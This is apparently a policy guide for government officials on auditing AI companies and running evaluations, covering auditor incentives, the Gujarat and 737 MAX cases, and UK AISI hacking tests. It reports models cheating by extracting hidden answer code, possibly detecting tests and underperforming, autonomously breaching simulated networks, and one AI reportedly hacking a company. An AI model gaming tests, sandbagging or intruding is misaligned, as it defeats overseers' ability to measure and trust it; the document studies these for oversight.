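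Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to check whether companies had kept their commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the item described.

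The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The results varied just as widely between promises:

| What the companies promised | How they scored |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 companies got the point |
| Help people identify AI-made images and audio | 92% on average |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average |
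| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies got the point |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company got the point |

Companies have a commercial reason to describe what their models can do, so the White House probably had little to do with the perfect score on that item. The 92% is also inflated, because half of the companies didn't make models that produce images or audio, and most of those got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

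Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but a company may have excellent security and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. A zero therefore means that outsiders couldn't confirm the company had kept its promise, which is still a serious weakness in an agreement meant to earn public trust.

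Vague wording made the scoring harder, and the two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta got the point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, but a stricter scorer could reasonably have withheld it because the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material.

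The study also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the text better. To measure the effect of a promise, an official would need a record of what each company did before signing, which is easy to collect at the time but very hard to reconstruct later.

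Wang and colleagues recommend making promises more specific, fitting them to each company's business and requiring public progress reports, perhaps after six months. For the White House Accord, that would mean reports at the end of March 2027. The advice to fit promises to each business also applies to the accord, because Nvidia, which mostly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because anyone could look for the promised safety frameworks. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, had signed later. The six other original signatories faced no penalty.

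California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks, but counting these documents doesn't show whether companies follow them. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer complies with its own framework.

### Who chooses, pays and instructs the auditor

To address this problem, each company in the Accord promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. Avani Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the text doesn't specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a thorough investigation or a brief review by a friendly consultant.

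Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and could gain business from rules that favour accredited auditors. But anyone can read the two-page Accord and confirm that the definitions are missing. An official who wants to fill the gap has to settle five questions:

| Question | White House Accord | A stricter arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | A public body, from a list of qualified firms |
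| Who pays? | The company | A common fund that all the companies pay into |
| What may the auditor see? | The text doesn't specify | The model with and without its safeguards, test logs, incident records and staff |
| Who receives the report? | A committee of the company's board | The board and the government, with a public summary |
| What competence must the auditor have? | The text doesn't specify | Experience of both testing AI models and auditing companies |

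Access may be the hardest of these to agree on. Trump told reporters on the day of the signing that it is very hard for outsiders to examine these models because they are so complex (Duball). An auditor who sees only the company's summary of its tests can do little to check whether that summary is accurate.

Competence depends partly on combining people with different skills. Desai observes that technical testers understand how models behave and how attackers work, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, so neither group can do the whole job alone. Desai also argues that a firm that helped design a company's controls shouldn't audit them. A lawyer can spot this conflict by reading old contracts.

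Auditors must also decide whether to examine a model or a company. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball notes that developers change their models almost weekly, so he prefers to regulate the company and its practices. An annual audit of one model could be out of date before the auditor finishes it. A sensible compromise is to audit the company's controls once a year and repeat the most important tests at each major release.

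Illinois has gone further than the Accord. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Other provisions that the Accord lacks include rules on auditors' access and on reporting and publishing the audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

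The Illinois audits check whether a developer follows its own stated protocols, as Akerman explains. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. The audits might encourage companies to promise less, since an auditor can find fault with every specific sentence in a framework. Officials can watch for this without technical help by comparing each year's framework with the last and asking about every promise that has disappeared. Hadfield and Clark describe a similar weakness in ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which a business must set objectives such as fairness but decides for itself what they mean in technical terms.

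The day before the Accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a different arrangement, in which a federal clearinghouse created by Congress would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from AI companies to fund the audits, and assign an auditor to each company. Auditors would have much less reason to please a company that could neither hire nor dismiss them.

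The proposal's opt-in fees are a weakness, because a company that expects a bad audit can stay out unless customers or the government treat its absence as a warning sign. Political influence could also be a problem. The Federation wants private auditors to do the testing because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the government would directly oversee the clearing house, so a president who wanted to protect or punish a company might try to influence who audits it.

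### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work.

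Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of those in each region for a new system, which made four changes:

1. Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor and had to use that one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
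3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

The other plants kept the old system, and the agency secretly checked some of their readings too. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false report.

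Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, in which someone else chose and paid them. This suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit and would now find out about them.

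The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence didn't come from the randomised comparison. An official who copies only the cheapest part, such as random assignment, may not get the same results.

### Using the same design for AI

A low price is the easiest warning sign to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, audits often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that auditors sometimes didn't take them. An official can ask what an AI company paid its auditor, then ask a testing organisation what the listed tests would cost to run. If the tests would cost $2 million and the company paid $200,000, the auditor probably relied on the company's own results.

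A central fund would also be simple to set up for six large companies. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, since few firms can test frontier models and many of those already work for a developer. A public body could exclude firms with conflicts of interest and choose randomly among the rest. If only one firm were left, officials would know that the market was too small for independent audits.

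Backchecks need some redesign to work with so few companies. When 20% of readings are repeated across hundreds of plants, every auditor risks being checked. With six AI companies audited once a year, checking 20% of audits would cover only about one company annually. It would be better to repeat part of every audit. If an auditor made up ten of 200 test results, someone who repeated 40 of the tests at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the invented results.

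Repeating an auditor's test of an AI model may give a different result, either by chance or because the company has changed the model since. The company would have to keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested, and whoever repeats the test would need to allow for ordinary variation before accusing anyone of lying. A government testing body is the obvious candidate to repeat the tests.

The effect on emissions may be harder to reproduce with AI companies. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, and the state's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Accord. Legislators and customers would still learn from honest reports which companies have poor controls, but companies might respond less than the factories did. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

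### How the FAA delegated checks on the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers do much of the work of certifying aircraft, although the Federation of American Scientists presents the process as a model of independent testing. Boeing employees could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA lacked the staff to examine everything itself, and the employees knew the aircraft better.

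Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing first designed its MCAS software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and gave it more power to move the tail. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about this change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials.

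Investigators in the House of Representatives found another omission. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, while federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing didn't give the FAA this result, which an official with no knowledge of aerodynamics could have understood immediately.

The problem was weak oversight as well as deception. Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's oversight as "grossly underfunded and inadequate", and note that government inspectors had said so repeatedly before the crashes. An agency that delegates because it is short of staff may also have too few people to supervise the delegated work.

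The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it gave the agency approval over each of those employees and banned companies from pressuring them. Even after these reforms, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not put back the bolts that held it.

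Like the Boeing employees, the internal safety teams in the Accord check their employer's product and depend on that employer for their pay. A convenor could ask for protections like those in the 2020 law, such as a direct line to a government office and a ban on punishing staff who use it. The convenor could also require a company to report any significant change it makes to a model after testing. Changes to MCAS after its original design made it much more dangerous, and an AI model can likewise gain new tools or weaker safeguards after an auditor approves it.

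### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will need private firms to do much of the technical work, and want to give those firms a formal role as regulators. In their scheme, the government decides what result it wants and licenses firms that can show their methods achieve it. AI companies must hire one of the licensed firms, but they can choose which one and switch between them. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

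In the main example, which concerns biological weapons, a panel of experts would license firms to attack frontier models in search of weaknesses. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its testing justifies high confidence that a model does not help terrorists produce certain dangerous toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its requirements as attacks improve. A lawyer could administer this scheme, but the panel would make the hardest judgements.

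The scheme could make the government's job more manageable, since Hadfield and Clark imagine it supervising five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But frontier AI has far fewer companies, and they concede that a field with only two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. The idea therefore seems better suited to hospitals or banks that use AI than to the six companies that signed the Accord.

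Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the company would also choose and pay the firm that checks it, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. They answer that licensed firms would compete on cost and efficiency but would all have to meet the government's standard. But Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences, and 29% of their audits still contained a false reading. The threat of losing a licence works only if the government finds out when a firm has done a bad job. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the credit rating agencies that judged risky investments had no formal government oversight.

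A government can most easily judge the firms it licenses to regulate AI companies when failures are common. With self-driving cars, for example, it can count accidents and compare the firms' records. But it can't wait for a biological attack to learn that a firm's tests were poor. It could instead plant a problem and see who reports it, an approach from economic theory that Duflo and colleagues mention. A government testing body could give every licensed firm a model with a hidden weakness and see which firms find it.

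Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that accepts oversight from a government-authorised private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This could be a strong incentive. Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI is facing a class action after its AI hacked the company Hugging Face (Duball). Ball's protection might not help in a case like OpenAI's, where no customer misused the model. It would also make careless oversight more harmful, because people hurt by a customer's misuse could lose the chance to sue the developer.

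Hadfield and Clark say their scheme would not remove the government's need for technical staff. Officials without technical training could write the licence conditions, check for conflicts of interest and hold a hearing before revoking a firm's licence. The government's technical staff would have to judge the quality of a firm's attacks on a model, design the hidden weaknesses and notice when last year's methods no longer worked. Without them, the government would have to rely on the licensed firms to tell it whether they deserved their licences.

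## Running a government evaluation of an AI model

A government that can evaluate a model itself has less need to trust what companies, auditors or licensed regulators tell it about the model. An administrator can make many of the decisions in an evaluation, but others require a specialist, and a mistake in one of those can make a dangerous model look harmless.

UK AISI published a useful example on 1 December 2026. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and tested whether three OpenAI models could break into it without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

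| Step | What an administrator can decide | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the government will do about each possible result | Whether any test could answer the question |
| Access agreement | How long access lasts, and who controls publication | Which versions of the model, tools and logs to ask for |
| Tasks | Which harm to study | Building realistic tasks that work |
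| Elicitation | Whose resources to imitate, such as a lone criminal's or a foreign state's | Choosing prompts and tools, and finding out why runs failed |
| Comparison | Which people or earlier models to compare with | Making the comparison fair |
| Scoring | What counts as success, before the test starts | Detecting cheating and grading errors |
| Uncertainty | How much risk of missing a dangerous model is acceptable | Working out how many attempts that requires |
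| Report | What to publish, and when | Explaining how each flaw affects the result |

### The decision and the access agreement

An evaluation is worth running only if its result could change a decision. For example, a government worried about hacking might be deciding whether to ask a company to delay a model, or whether to warn hospitals and banks to improve their security. To check whether the result matters, the administrator can write down in advance what the government would do if the model succeeded and what it would do if the model failed. If the two answers are the same, the government can skip the evaluation.

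UK AISI's test helped check OpenAI's rating of its own model. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its top level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy mainly tested the second ability, and UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

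Officials also have to decide which models to test. UK AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently, so officials can't limit hacking tests to products for security experts (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

The government and the company then need to agree on access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with some safeguards removed. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding tool and answered a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary METR published.

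METR disclosed these terms at the top of the summary, so readers can take them into account. A government should try to get better terms. It could give the company ten working days to check a draft for factual errors and dangerous details, but keep control of the conclusions. As with an audit, the company should also keep a copy of the tested version and report later changes. A lawyer can negotiate these terms, but may need a specialist to explain why the testers want the chain of thought.

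### Choosing the tasks

The cheapest tests ask a model questions, but a model that knows how an attack works may not be able to carry one out. UK AISI has used short hacking puzzles that each test one skill. Real attacks combine dozens of steps, so UK AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The testers had put a weak route in the network for models to find.

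The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest test network so far. The network was built without a deliberate way in, which makes the test more realistic, because real companies don't leave one on purpose. But this can make a failure harder to interpret, since the network might have no way in at all. The Astra models solved it, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't have failed because the task was impossible.

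According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. The network had separate areas for corporate work, management and research. Its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and individual machines ran software designed to block attacks. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but without a login. It had to take control of the research area by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password.

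A specialist has to build the simulated network, but an administrator can check whether the task matches the harm that worries the government. For example, an attacker who wants to steal research over several months has to remain unnoticed. Recovering a password in a simulation doesn't test whether a model can do that, however difficult the network is.

### Elicitation

Elicitation can change a result completely. It includes building a harness, the software that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which models tried to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. An official who saw only the first ranking would have greatly underestimated the danger from the other 17 models.

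Testers also choose the prompts, the time limit and the amount of text a model may produce. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to break into Zero Energy, might have succeeded with a larger budget or different prompting. Its failures under the test's conditions therefore don't prove that nobody could use it to break into a similar network.

An administrator who can't write the prompts can still ask whether the model's score was rising when the testers stopped. If doubling the time limit raised its success rate from 20% to 35%, the testers probably haven't found its full ability. The administrator can also ask someone to read the failed runs and explain each failure. The testers should allow more time if the model ran out of it, but if a bug in the testing software kept the model from opening a file, they should fix the bug and run the test again.

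The right amount of elicitation depends on whom the government is worried about. A teenager may use a public chatbot with a simple prompt, while a foreign intelligence service could spend months building a harness. A government worried about espionage should therefore give its testers resources comparable to such a service's or assume that their score is too low.

### Comparing and scoring

A success rate means little unless the official knows how a person or an older model would do on the same task. UK AISI estimated that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. A report could accurately describe this as a 30% success rate or as completing 69% of the steps on average. The success rate is better for judging whether a full attack would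 succeed, but the average number of steps can give an early warning, because a rise from 10 to 22 shows that models are getting closer to finishing the attack.

All-or-nothing scoring can make progress look more sudden than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses a wider range of hacking tasks, shows a less extreme change:

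| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | None solved | None solved |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. This may be chance, or the difficulty labels may be a poor guide to what AI models find hard. Officials should therefore be careful with claims that a model "only" solves easy tasks.

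Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter tasks at least once. This is different from an average success rate. A model that tried each of 22 tasks ten times and solved each exactly once would have solved all of them at least once, but its average success rate would be only 10%. That average would understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

Uplift trials can become outdated quickly. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI models didn't make novices more successful at complex biological work. One possible explanation was that the novices lacked hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. In one comparison, a 2026 model gave the correct advice where a mid-2025 model had not. The trial may have described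 the 2025 models accurately, but officials shouldn't cite it as evidence that today's models can't help a novice. They should always ask which models a trial's participants used.

Testers also need a rule for handling cheating by the model. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the final score depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

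Before a test, the administrator can decide how to score a model that steals the answer. Stealing should count as a failure in a test of how well the model writes software, but it may be the most important result in a test of whether the model can get around restrictions. Publishing the score both with and without the stolen answers lets readers see how much this decision affects it.

### What a series of failures can prove

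Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at an attack. It might be incapable, or it might have been unlucky. If it has the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would make the observed failures less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value comes from this equation:

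(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

After ten failures, the model's true success rate could therefore still be about 26%. More attempts reduce that upper limit:

| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 20 or more failures, an official can get close to the right answer by dividing three by the number of attempts.

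Even a 5% success rate may be too high, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, whether the testers failed ten times or 60.

A minister might want to be confident that someone with ten tries has at most a 10% chance of breaking in. The model would have to fail about 285 times in a row to show that. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, running the model would cost about $48,000. A government can easily afford that for an important decision, but its testers would need enough copies of the network to run many attempts at the same time.

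The same kind of calculation applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under the test conditions is at least 78%, at the same level of confidence. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the standard 95% interval for its true success rate is much wider, from about 7% to 65%.

These calculations account only for chance and can't correct for weak elicitation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the testers had stopped every run after five hours, they would have recorded 12 failures and calculated an upper limit of 22%. That limit would have been roughly right for five-hour attacks, but wrong for an attacker who could keep the model running all weekend.

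Sixty runs with the same time limit might well all have failed. The upper limit on the success rate would have fallen to 5%, and the result would have looked more convincing without being a more accurate measure of the model's ability. A missing tool, a bad prompt or a bug in the harness can have the same effect. Because the fault affects every attempt, 60 failures are closer to one failed test than to 60 independent ones.

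Testers can catch some of these problems by including a few tasks that the model has already solved elsewhere. If the model fails those too, the setup is probably broken. Testers can also try several harnesses, because 20 failures with each of three good harnesses would be more reassuring than 60 failures with one.

### How to read the Zero Energy report

UK AISI's report includes many qualifications. For each one, an official can ask whether it means the results overstate or understate how dangerous the model would be in the situation the government cares about.

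| Condition of the test | How a non-specialist should read it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking safeguards were off | The result measures the model's ability, and an ordinary user would probably get much less help |
| Nobody was watching the network or responding | The model might do worse against a company with an alert security team |
| A setup error gave the models extra access | The result is weaker evidence that they could break in from outside |
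| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | The attack might be harder on a network that uses it |
| The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026 | A fully updated network might be safer, but many real ones are out of date |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | The models had fewer ways in but also less to search through |
| The models had no internet access or human help | A real attacker who provided both might do better |

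Testing without safeguards is the right choice for measuring a model's ability, even though it can look unfair to the company. Safeguards can fail, and someone might steal the model's files and remove them. To find out what a member of the public could do with the model, the government would need a second test in which skilled people tried to get around the safeguards.

The lack of active defenders limits the result more. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity. A model whose activity is easy to notice could succeed there but get caught within an hour at a well-run bank. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the Astra models can avoid detection, or how much damage they could do before someone stopped them.

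The setup error was in the network's router. Zorz quotes the report as explaining that the error let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. It still had no password, but the institute says it effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

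The result still has value, because real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee. But an official shouldn't cite the test as proof that the models can break into such a network from the outside. UK AISI plans to test the two cases separately in the next version, with models starting once from outside and once with a foothold.

Cost and time also need careful reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. News reports often gave the figures for the newer model's single best run, which took just over five hours and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect. Thesis9 also points out that some coverage compared the five hours with the five months UK AISI needed to build the network. That comparison is meaningless because building a network and attacking it are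 different tasks.

The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability under these conditions, since better prompting or a larger budget could only reveal more. But the models may do worse against real companies, which may have defenders and no faulty router. An official could accurately tell a minister that, without safeguards, both Astra models can reliably take over a small, well-built network that nobody is guarding, once they have some access to its internal systems. That is already good reason for companies to improve their security, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

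### Short access, old tests and suspicious models

Testers often get a model late. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's launch. OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results two weeks later. The institute may have shared its findings with OpenAI and ministers much sooner, but the public couldn't read them before the launch.

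A short test favours questions that testers can answer quickly. In four days, a tester could complete only two runs of GPT-6 Astra's median length, one after the other. Running many at once helps, but testers would still have little time to read the logs or repair a mistake like the router error. A company might also give only partial access, such as the model without its chain of thought, or a version that it later changes. An administrator can ask for more time and better access, and can insist that the report state what the testers didn't get.

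Tests also become outdated. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that UK AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year and slightly more than doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Later models progressed faster than even the new estimate implied.

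The models solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI used it. Once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous or how fast the models' abilities are growing. A government should start building the next test before models have solved the current one. It should also keep some old tasks so that testers can compare new models with earlier ones.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately perform badly. This makes reassuring results less reliable than alarming ones. A model that breaks into a network clearly has the ability to do so, even if it detected the test. But if it fails or refuses to try, it may be responding to the test. Specialists can make tasks more realistic and search the model's reasoning for signs that it detected the test, but they can't completely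 rule this out. An administrator should therefore want stronger evidence to accept that a model is safe than to accept that it is dangerous.

### DualChem and what a contractor can't decide

A government can work with outside companies to build some of its tests. In February 2025 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The first result was DualChem, a benchmark of dual-use chemistry questions, which came out 20 months later.

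The government chose chemistry as the subject of Scale's benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI and other government experts helped decide the benchmark's scope and question types. Chemists then wrote 600 questions on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The NSA's hacking tests are classified, so developers can't train on those either.

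In *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), more than 30 models answered an average of about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67%. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. The models often recognised that a question could be dangerous but usually answered it anyway. Compared with human experts, they were also poor at judging how dangerous a question was.

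CAISSI still has to interpret these numbers. Someone who answers more chemistry questions correctly may still be unable to make a weapon, because that also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the same gap between test scores and real danger in biology. The rise from 32% to 48% is a good reason to investigate further, perhaps with a harmless laboratory task, but it doesn't measure how much more likely an attack has become.

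The choice of participants also affects the result. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers wanted to know how much a novice could gain, but a chemistry graduate isn't a novice in the ordinary sense. Someone without that training might gain more because they know less, or gain less because they can't recognise a bad answer. The government has to decide which group it is worried about and test people from that group.

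The government must also decide how often a model should refuse. A model that answers a dual-use question may be helping a student, so the high rate of answers isn't automatically a failure. Refusing all 600 questions would frustrate many legitimate chemists. The government can't leave this decision to a contractor, because how much useful research to give up for a small reduction in the risk of an attack is a political question.

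Scale seems to accept this division of work. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said that Scale could easily build similar tests "over and over again" in other fields. He may be right, but Scale benefits if the government agrees, and Scale works for both private companies and public bodies. CAISSI should ask which of the tested developers are Scale's customers, and have its own staff repeat a random sample of the tests.

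CAISSI will also need to keep the questions secret. Unless testers run a model on computers they control, the developer's servers receive every question they ask. CAISSI can require developers to delete the questions after each test, but it may be hard to confirm that they did. It would be safer to hold back 100 of the questions and use them only occasionally. If a new model scored 80% on the regular questions and 55% on the reserved ones, CAISSI would have good reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the regular ones.

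## Staffing, funding and protecting an evaluation unit

To run its own tests and rely on the results, a government needs staff who know how to test AI systems and are free to report bad news. Building such a unit mostly involves hiring, budgeting and legal drafting, which officials without technical training know well. They can also ruin a good unit by handling this work badly, for example by leaving it without a permanent director for months.

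### What a unit needs

Testing a model takes several kinds of specialist. Engineers build the simulated networks and the software that lets the model use tools. Machine-learning researchers bring out the model's full ability. Hackers, biologists or chemists judge whether a task resembles a real attack, and a statistician works out how many attempts the test needs.

AI companies can pay the specialists an evaluation unit needs several times a civil servant's salary. Few governments could justify matching that, but they could afford to close part of the gap. Paying 20 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is a lot for a small unit but very little for a national government. The main obstacle is therefore often the civil service's pay rules.

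Slow hiring also reduces a unit's capacity substantially. Suppose specialists stay for three years, each vacancy takes nine months to fill, and a new employee needs three months to become useful. Each post is then empty or held by a beginner for 12 of every 45 months, so the unit loses 27% of its capacity. An administrator acting alone can cut that loss to 13% by filling vacancies in two months.

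A unit needs its own computing power to run open-weight models and to keep test questions off developers' servers. It also needs secure rooms and staff with security clearances, which can take months to obtain. NIST describes CAISI's national security evaluations as unclassified, so the centre has to work on some of the most serious hacking questions with agencies that handle classified information.

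The unit also needs access to models before release, legal authority to require that access if a company refuses, and freedom to publish its results. Freedom to publish is the easiest to neglect, because a unit that loses it can keep testing as before. But hospitals, legislators and outside researchers then learn nothing from the tests, and nobody outside government can spot mistakes in them.

### CAISSI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office compared

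The three main public bodies have very different strengths. Some of the British and European figures below date from 2024 or 2025.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | November 2023 | November 2023, out of a taskforce from earlier that year | 2024 |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
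| Money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a federal loan | About $80 million to $90 million a year | An initial €46.5 million for all its work |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy staff |
| Pay | Federal scales, which for most staff stop just under $200,000 | Up to £145,000, including a technical allowance | EU scales, with many specialists on fixed-term contracts |
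| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to demand it |
| Power to act on a result | None | None | Orders and fines |

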